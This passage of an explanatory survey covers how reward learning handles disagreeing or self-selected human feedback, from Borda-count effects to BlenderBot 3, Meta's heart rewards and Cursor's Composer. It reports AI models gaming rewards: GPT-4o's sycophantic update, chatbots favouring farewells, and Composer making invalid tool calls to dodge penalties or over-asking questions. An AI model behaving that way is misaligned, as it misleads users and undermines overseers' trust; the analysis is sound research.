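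Experiments that simulate disagreement as random error don't show what happens when trainers consistently want different things. Páez Franco trained agents on three control tasks and reversed some of the simulated trainers' preferences at random. Reversing 25 percent made the agents significantly worse at landing a spacecraft and at walking on two legs. Reversing 50 percent at random would remove all information about what the trainers wanted. But if two trainers consistently hold opposite preferences, a program can still learn both sets, provided each preference is labeled with the trainer who gave it.

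### Prompts with more than one acceptable answer

Some disagreements arise only because the trainers are asked to pick one option. If the player asks the housemates for their favourite music, Ana picks jazz and Ben picks techno, but both might list piano if it asked what music they would accept.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 20 people in Malaysia. Three language models each answered every prompt, on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. They could accept all the answers or none.

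On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers each had the support of two or more participants. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The published counts imply that two participants agreed about an answer between 58 and 68 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent if they had accepted answers at random.

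The written reasons are better evidence, since they show people had coherent grounds for accepting the discarded answers. Chua and colleagues also found that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. Their objection to forced choice doesn't depend on the 79 percent either, because making everyone pick one answer always produces a winner, even if most people would have been happy with several.

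### How one reward model picks a winner

A gym asks its members to compare three playlists. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers honestly and consistently. The table shows the share of members who prefer each row's playlist to each column's.

| Playlist | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
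| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, or Borda count, although 60 percent of members prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count if trainers compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its real average win rate:

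average of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))) = average of P(y preferred to z)

Here y is the option and z ranges over the options it is compared with. Raising r(y) raises the left side, so the option with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

The formula matches averages, so the model can be wrong about individual pairs. For the gym, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58 percent of members prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do. More data from the same members wouldn't correct this.

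If the gym removes C, A wins with 0.6 to B's 0.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Playlist C could be B with an advertisement in the middle, which would explain why everyone prefers B to C. In that case, adding a worse version of B is enough to make B win.

According to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies of an answer can change the scores of other answers in standard reward learning. This matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer, with different wording or length. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. The designer must then decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

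The winner also depends on which pairs people compare. If the gym's members compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, A gets the highest score. A also wins if the gym first replaces each split vote with the majority's choice, as many developers do. The reward model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A ranks first because it beats both B and C.

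Later training can magnify a small lead in reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, the ideal policy multiplies each option's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the option's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the player originally picked A and B equally often, B's lead of about 0.31 makes it 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1, and about 21 times as likely when β is 10.

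### Strong feelings and mild ones

Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. That can be sensible in a gym, but it can also hurt a minority with much more at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose the information leaves each of 80 wealthy students 1 point worse off and each of 20 poorer students 10 points better off. Including it would give a net gain of 120 points, but 80 percent of users vote against it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

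If students gave ratings on a common scale, average ratings would favour including the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that following the people with the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous. They proved that, in general, no method can rank options by their average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons are collected.

If each trainer answers only once, an even split between jazz lovers and techno lovers looks the same as general indifference. If each trainer answers twice, the devoted listeners stick to their choice, while the indifferent ones often switch. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per trainer are enough to estimate how common each type of trainer is. Response times may also help show how strongly trainers feel.

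### Predicting a range of rewards

A designer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, every answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If A's mean is higher by 1, A wins 92 percent of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64 percent when both are 2. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

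The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Some trainers had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model was trained without information about which question each trainer had answered. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer and how often, on ordinary prompts, it picked the answer people had found more helpful. The last two rows use the version with fixed scores.

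| Reward model | Training data | Preferred harmful answer (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Range of scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1 percent | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Predicting a range of scores helped when the researchers judged each answer by its lowest 1 percent of predicted scores, but not when they used the mean. Using the lowest scores penalizes an answer that does badly by either of the two standards. It also lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points compared with the standard model.

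The researchers tested choices between ready-made answers and didn't use the result to train a chatbot. The conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method represents people with different values. The model also treats the scores of two answers as independent, although the person who loves jazz may be the same person who hates techno.

A wide range shows that the data is missing something, but doesn't identify what. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes a related approach, training automatic judges to predict how people's preferences divide. Such a judge might predict that 60 percent of the gym's members prefer playlist A to playlist B, but the gym would still have to decide which one to play.

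### Improving the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed making the group with the lowest reward as well off as possible. Apart from the usual penalty for moving too far from earlier behaviour, the objective is:

choose the policy π that maximizes the smallest E[r_u] over all groups u

E[r_u] is the average reward that group u's reward model gives the policy's answers. To find the groups, the program starts with several reward models, assigns each trainer to the one that best predicts their choices, and refits each model to its trainers. It repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups stop changing. Then, in every round of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

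In the first experiment, 80 percent of simulated trainers wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. A language model trained with a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because the same review can satisfy both groups.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of trainers with different preferences. The researchers first varied the size of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

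| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

Even when the majority had only twice as many trainers as the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that using a single reward must leave a group worse off by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller or its tastes more distinctive.

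They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. In one of three pairs of groups, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60 percent by the second's. A model trained with a single reward, learned from a 10:1 mixture of the two groups, won 55.1 and 45.1 percent. Compared with a single reward learned from equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF's average gain across the three pairs was only 1.4 to 4.8 points, on 50 test prompts. The method may protect minorities well, but this evidence comes from simulated trainers in two groups, and the researchers told the program how many groups to look for.

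MaxMin also has to compare rewards between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change the choices they predict, so the group's comparisons can't show which set of scores is right. But the constant can change which group seems worst off. Suppose the gym's majority values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The MaxMin policy plays A a third of the time and B two thirds, which gives both groups 1.33. If the minority's scores are all higher by 1, the policy plays A two thirds of the time and B a third.

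### A reward model for each person

With a reward model for each person, the player doesn't need to assume that Ana belongs to a group, but it's hard to get enough data from each person. Most of Cobot's users, for example, gave too little feedback to train separate policies well.

Low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, reduces the amount of data each person has to supply. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on this method, which learns a few scoring functions from everybody's comparisons and describes each person by how they combine them:

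r_Ana(y) = w₁v₁(y) + w₂v₂(y) + …

The functions v₁, v₂ and so on are the same for everyone, and only the weights w are specific to Ana. If one function happened to capture energy and another captured singing, the player could learn two numbers for Ana instead of a whole reward model. But if nobody else shared Ben's taste for techno, the shared functions might not represent it.

Recent results suggest that personal reward models aren't yet very accurate. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to judge personalized answers. Their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Trained human judges also agreed only moderately with each other. The ratings didn't come solely from the people the answers were meant for, so the result is better evidence about predicting a general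 judgment of personalization than about predicting what Ana will like.

General-purpose models do poorly on disputed answers too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined the examples on which the largest share of pairs of human raters disagreed. None of the automatic scores it tested had a rank correlation above 0.34 with the average human score. The average is a strange target for those examples, though, because it may not match any rater's opinion.

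Developers also need a way to choose between personal reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how such models ranked on a benchmark with how they ranked when developers used them to select answers or train a language model. On the new benchmark, the correlation was 0.26 for selecting answers and 0.37 for training. On the two other benchmarks, it was at most 0.14. Even the new benchmark's correlations are low enough that a model that does well on it could still perform poorly in use.

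Personalization also assumes that people have steady preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this first. Otherwise, a personal model may learn Ana's reaction to a question's wording as if it were her taste.

### Choosing a rule by its properties

Another approach starts from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. Designers first decide which properties, or axioms, the aggregation rule must have, then look for a rule that has them.

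Unanimity, the least controversial requirement, means that if every trainer prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. Majority consistency requires that an option most trainers rank first comes first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also considers pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's choices between pairs form a ranking, the rewards should produce the same ranking. The gym's reward model satisfies unanimity by placing B above C, but fails both majority tests by placing B above A.

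A reward model that scores answers by a limited set of features can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a model knows only the tempo of three playlists, which have 100, 101 and 140 beats per minute. Everyone likes the 101 playlist best and the 140 playlist least. The model learns from the large differences in tempo that slower is better, so it ranks the 100 playlist above the 101 playlist, although every listener prefers the reverse. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that linear reward models in general, and some richer ones, can fail in the same way.

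Adding another feature could fix the model here. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a more general fix, which adds a correction to each option's linear score and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. But the main reason for having a reward model is to score new answers, and corrections to known options don't by themselves show how to do that.

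*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces several training losses, each of which leads to a different classical voting rule. Choosing a loss therefore makes the choice of rule explicit, but no loss satisfies every axiom, so system designers still have to decide which axioms to give up.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers are preferred to any other policy's at least half the time on average, instead of scoring answers on a single reward scale. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, a third of the gym's members rank jazz, techno, piano; a third rank techno, piano, jazz; and a third rank piano, jazz, techno. Two thirds then prefer jazz to techno, two thirds prefer techno to piano, and two thirds prefer piano to jazz. The Nash policy plays each genre a third of the time.

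But if one option beats each of the others in a majority vote, the Nash policy always picks it. In the first gym it plays A every time, so 40 percent of the members always hear the playlist they like least.

The main argument for Nash learning is a proof about its worst case. Halpern and colleagues assume that every trainer's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that trainers choose more consistently as a number η rises. They divide the best possible average reward by the average reward each method achieves. For large η, this ratio can reach about η/2 with Nash learning, and no method that gets one comparison per trainer can guarantee a lower ratio. With a standard reward model and no penalty for changing the policy, the ratio can reach at least about η. A high η makes the problem harder because trainers who nearly always pick their favourite reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. The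 proof doesn't show how much either method would lose with ordinary trainers.

### One policy or many

A shared policy makes most sense when people have similar goals or too little data to train separate models. The policy can use everyone's feedback to answer a prompt that a particular user has never seen. Designers also have only one model's behaviour to check. In the jailbreak experiment, for example, a user who wanted a harmful answer would have been a poor judge of whether the chatbot should give it.

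Individual policies are better when people can receive different answers without affecting each other. A college chatbot can tell poorer students about the Pell Grant and leave it out for the rest, whereas majority voting would sacrifice one group's interests for a small convenience to the other. Individual policies may still hide acceptable alternatives. Chua and colleagues point out that a system can learn each person's preferences separately and still keep only one winning answer for each prompt.

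Separate reward models could show that 60 percent of the gym's members want A and 40 percent want B, but the music player can't play both at once because the gym has only one set of speakers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* therefore learns individual rewards first, then applies a social choice rule to reach a single decision.

The members could hear B every evening because nobody ranks it last, or A every evening because most people prefer it. They could also take turns, with A on six evenings out of ten and B on four, which gives each group its favourite in proportion to its size. But someone who comes only on Tuesdays may never hear theirs. A shared policy settles this conflict in advance, while individual policies leave it open until people enter the same room. In both cases, somebody has to decide how much a large group's mild preference should count against a small group's strong one.

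## Systems that learn from the reactions of the public

The gym knows its members and can ask each of them to compare the playlists. Suppose it instead adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its app and lets the music player learn from the button presses. A new track plays to 1,000 people. 900 of them quite like it, and 1 percent of those press thumbs-up. The other 100 strongly dislike it, and 20 percent of those press thumbs-down. The player receives 9 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, even though 90 percent of the listeners liked the track.

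The result is skewed even though nobody lied or pressed the wrong button, because people chose for themselves whether to respond. Statisticians call this self-selection. A million more listeners wouldn't help, since the ratio of pluses to minuses would stay the same. The player could correct for the skew if it had each group's rate of pressing, but that rate can't be calculated from the presses alone. Nine pluses could come from 900 people who press 1 percent of the time or from 45 who press 20 percent of the time.

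Cobot's trainers also selected themselves, but Cobot could detect who was in the room. The developers of a public service often know little about the people who stay silent, and each change they make to the system also changes who responds. If the 100 people who hate the track leave the gym, every remaining press will be a plus, even though nobody likes the track more than before.

### Asking strangers about their photographs

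In most of the systems described so far, the trainer was already paying attention, but the agent in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had to persuade people to respond. It chose photographs that people had posted on Instagram and commented with questions about them, such as what a table was made of. The answers trained a vision model to answer questions about images. Every comment began by disclosing that it came from a computer science research project, and paid workers checked each question for offensive content before it was posted.

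A reply told the agent two things. Its content was a label for the vision model, and the fact that it came at all was feedback on the question. The researchers combined these in one reward:

reward = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The interaction reward predicts whether a question will get an informative answer, based on which earlier questions did. The knowledge reward is high when the vision model is unsure of the answer. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two rewards. Unlike TAMER or COACH, this agent learns from silence, which it always treats as evidence against the question.

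An invented example shows why the score needs both parts. Suppose a question about the colour of a shirt has a 0.5 chance of an answer, and the vision model's uncertainty is 0.1. For a question about whether a tool suits left-handed people, the numbers are 0.05 and 0.8, and for a question about what a lamp post is made of, they are 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 1 the agent asks about the shirt, and with α = 0 it asks about the tool. With α = 0.5 it asks about the lamp post, which scores 0.45, compared with 0.3 for the shirt and 0.425 for the tool.

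Krishna and colleagues ran four versions over eight months. Three chose from patterns learned from realistic human questions, while the fourth could put words together freely.

| Version | Final response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | Vision model reached 39.4% accuracy |
| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Interaction reward only | Highest of the four | Asked mostly about colours and times of day, and the vision model didn't improve |
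| Both rewards, free wording | 6% | Questions became incoherent, and the researchers stopped it |

The version with only the knowledge reward asked more questions than the version with both rewards, but it got about 30,000 answers, compared with 70,000 for the other, because its questions were long and hard and people ignored them. The version with only the interaction reward learned to ask what people liked answering, and it collected thousands of answers that were of no use to the vision model.

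The successful version also drifted towards easy questions. By the end it asked more about colours and materials, and less about how many cars were in a picture or why a man was wearing gloves. A vision model trained this way gets less practice at counting, even if counting is useful. When human editors reworded the agent's questions without changing their purpose, the response rate rose only to 37 percent, so clumsy phrasing wasn't the main reason people didn't respond.

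The public's answers were still useful, since training on the same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.2 to 17.5 percent. The test used photographs from social media, which favours answers collected there, but the main reason to learn from the public is to get data that match real use.

The researchers couldn't tell whether a silent person disliked the question, didn't know the answer or never saw the comment. The agent couldn't learn anybody's habits, because it spread its questions over hundreds of thousands of people instead of returning to the same ones. The main conflict was between what people were willing to answer and what the designers wanted the agent to learn. Conflict between trainers played little part, since most questions had a right answer and each photograph had its own owner. This also meant that if somebody jokingly called their dog a bear,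 no second trainer contradicted them.

### BlenderBot 3's helpful and hostile users

A public chatbot gets plenty of conversation, but some users want to see it misbehave. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, open to adults in the United States. Users could give any of the chatbot's messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, and the chatbot then apologized. Meta stored the reactions and planned to retrain the chatbot on them in large batches, rather than have it learn during the conversation.

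The following year, Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of these conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Only 31 percent of users reacted to anything. They rated about 4.5 percent of the chatbot's messages, roughly half up and half down. To find out what the reactions meant, the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, with three people voting on each.

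| User's reaction | Messages the crowdworkers judged good (%) |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7 |
| None | 82.5 |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5 |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2 |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8 |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4 |

A thumbs-up raised the odds that a message was good only from about 4.7 to 1 to about 8.7 to 1, while a complaint that the message was off topic cut them to about 0.6 to 1. Complaints therefore carried more information than praise, even though the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with more than half of the messages that users had called nonsensical. The users weren't necessarily careless, because the crowdworkers had to guess what a user had meant to ask.

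The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and 26 percent of conversations met this definition. Crowdworkers judged fewer than half of the human messages in these conversations to be good, compared with three quarters in the rest. The ratings from adversarial conversations still had some value.

Hostile users reacted to about 3.1 percent of messages, compared with 5.0 percent in ordinary conversations. Their thumbs-ups still tended to go to better messages. In hostile conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9 percent of the messages with a thumbs-up and 76.6 percent of those with no reaction. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7 and 84.8 percent. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was genuine.

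### Finding trolls by their record

Some people deliberately press the wrong button, and researchers usually can't tell who they are. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced SafetyMix, a test in which the researchers knew which users were lying. A program had to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 labelled examples from users who supplied about ten each. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were simulated trolls, made by altering the labels on real messages.

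To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the examples into several parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels in that part. The first method removed each example on which the model and the user disagreed. The second removed every example from users who disagreed with the model too often. The third removed all examples from the users who disagreed most, then removed individual examples from the remaining users.

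A user's whole record is much better evidence of trolling than a single label. Suppose the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, half the users are trolls, and trolls flip 80 percent of their labels. A helper then disagrees with the model 20 percent of the time and a troll 68 percent. After one disagreement, the odds that the user is a troll are 3.4 to 1. If the user disagrees on seven labels out of ten, the odds rise to about 340 to 1, provided the model's errors are independent.

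The table shows the final program's percentage error rate for several kinds of troll. The last column gives the rate when the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove exactly the bad data.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls present | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Flipped 80% of labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
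| Labelled 80% at random | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Marked everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 5 |

Removing both worked best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last. Removing whole users was too blunt by itself, because most trolls label some things correctly. The filters also did little harm when there were no trolls. Against the ordinary trolls in the second row, however, only 54 percent of the data the combined method removed was troll data, and the rest was honest.

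In the last row, every filter in the table did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. If every subtle insult in the data is labelled "safe", the data contains no evidence that the people who supplied those examples are unreliable.

They also tried the idea on BlenderBot 3's live conversations, with a softer rule that scores each message partly by itself and partly by the user's other messages:

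score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

With α = 0.5, a doubtful message with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, and 0.45 if they average 0.3. On 527 messages that crowdworkers had judged, this rule identified the bad ones better than a rule that scored each message separately. But these were messages people had typed to the chatbot, and people who type bad messages don't necessarily press the wrong button.

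Xu and colleagues tested filtering on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. They trained a reward model on 94,428 reactions, and it was 80.7 percent accurate. Removing users who disagreed with the model too often raised its accuracy to 82.0 percent. This gain is far smaller than the one in SafetyMix, as one would expect if far fewer than half of the real users were lying.

A reward model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgments did much better, at 88.8 percent, and adding the filtered reactions raised this to 89.2 percent. But annotators also supplied the test's correct answers, so if users and crowdworkers wanted different things from a chatbot, the test would count the users' preferences as mistakes. The filter similarly treats people with unusual taste much like liars, as do estimates of trainers' reliability.

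Even imperfect reactions were useful once a reward model had learned from them. In a small version of the chatbot, training directly on the thumbs raised the share of good responses from 83.3 to 85.1 percent. Training a reward model on the thumbs first and having it label every message raised the share to 89.5 percent. These percentages come from another reward model, so they are only a rough guide. In the final evaluation of the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, 94.4 percent of responses were good, compared with 85.3 percent for the original.

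### When honest approval misled OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, and by 28 April the company was withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model sycophantic. Even without trolls manipulating the model, its answers not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

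OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

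This can happen without any change in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has 30 percent of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66, but at 50 percent the flattering answer does, 0.7 to 0.6. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights. It also reported no training run that left out only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed to the problem is uncertain.

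OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by assigning them to different people. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

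The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too, so the two results will agree even though neither is a good guide. The testers who had doubts used a different standard.

Many users in this case seem to have leaned the same way, and adding more trainers doesn't cancel a shared leaning. They weren't lying and, as far as the account shows, weren't badly divided. Each person may also have had conflicting reactions over time. Someone who enjoys hearing at midnight that quitting their job is brave may see it differently a month later, but they give the thumbs-up that night. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is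 harder to do, because nobody comes back a month later to report that advice turned out badly.

### What a heart measures

An experiment at Meta measured what can happen when a reward based on user approval gets more weight. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, using a million messages, of which 100,000 had one. They labelled the other 900,000 as negative examples, although most of those users had not reacted at all.

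The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave, across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained with it.

They then trained three versions of a language model, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

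| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 percent. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person may send many.

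People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned correctly where hearts appear, but it couldn't distinguish a good conversation from one that was ending, so training favoured farewells. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

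Self-selection also affected the tone. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and after training, the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Many of the hearts came from people who want company, but a shared model can use the same cheerful tone with someone who wants help with a tax form. If the tone irritates that person, the rate of hearts won't show it, because they probably weren't leaving hearts anyway.

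Some users also wanted things that Meta didn't want to provide. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead. They recommend using the heart score alongside other checks, and they think a better method would reward hearts only when the answer is also very helpful. They caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict than hearts, which makes OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight harder to carry out.

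### Training on what programmers do next

A service can collect feedback without buttons by observing what people do with its output. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor suggests the next edit while a programmer types. According to Cursor, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject. Programmers must accept or reject a suggestion to continue working, so the feedback doesn't come only from people who choose to give it.

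Acceptance still doesn't fully measure quality. Suppose one version of Tab makes 100 suggestions and programmers accept 40, while another makes only the 10 safest and they accept 9. The second has an acceptance rate of 90 percent but gives less than a quarter as much help. The system's choices determine which reactions it gets, as when Krishna and colleagues' agent kept asking about the colour of shirts.

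*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended this kind of training to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on request. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. If it finds no serious decline, it releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps the cycle short partly so that the rewards apply to the behaviour of the current model, or very nearly. Using older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

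In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept its edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. It also responded 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses also complicate the result, since people who wait less may complain less about the same code. Users can also keep an edit because they haven't noticed a bug in it.

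Training exploited two loopholes in Composer's reward. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call on a difficult task avoided the bad reward for a failed attempt. Training therefore made invalid calls on difficult tasks more common. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

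The other loophole was that Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky ones. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward limited how many Composer asked, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Both problems came from gaps in the rule that turned users' behaviour into numbers, not from disagreement between users, and changing the rule fixed them.

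Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because users who are trying to finish a job will object. This is more convincing for code than for conversation, since code that doesn't run annoys a programmer within minutes but flattery may please a reader for weeks. The argument also depends on what users can notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is soon enough for a programmer to see a broken command, but a security flaw may go undiscovered for a year.

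Cursor's users probably want different things, since one programmer likes being asked before every change and another just wants the job done. The company trains a single model for everyone, so it averages their reactions. It is looking into versions for particular organizations, which would separate some of these preferences. It also expects Composer to work for hours at a time without supervision. Users would then react less often, but to a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

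## Manipulation by trainers and of trainers

The trolls in SafetyMix wanted to spoil the result, but most people who mislead an agent probably want to get their way. Suppose each housemate has a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and the music player sets its volume to the average of the three. Ana wants 0.2, Ben wants 0.5, and Chloe wants 0.8. If they all set their dials honestly, the volume is 0.5. If Chloe turns hers up to 1.0, the volume rises to 0.57.

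This trick fails if the player uses the median, the middle one of the three values.

| Chloe's dial | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.4 |

Chloe wants a higher volume, but reporting any setting above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and reporting one below 0.5 lowers it. Ana wants a lower volume, and her report can only leave the median unchanged or raise it. Ben already has the volume he wants. The median is therefore strategyproof here, since nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

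### When the median works

The median is only safe from manipulation if people's preferences are single-peaked. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) give the standard definition in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. The options lie on a line, each person has one favourite, and of two options on the same side of the favourite, the person prefers the nearer one.

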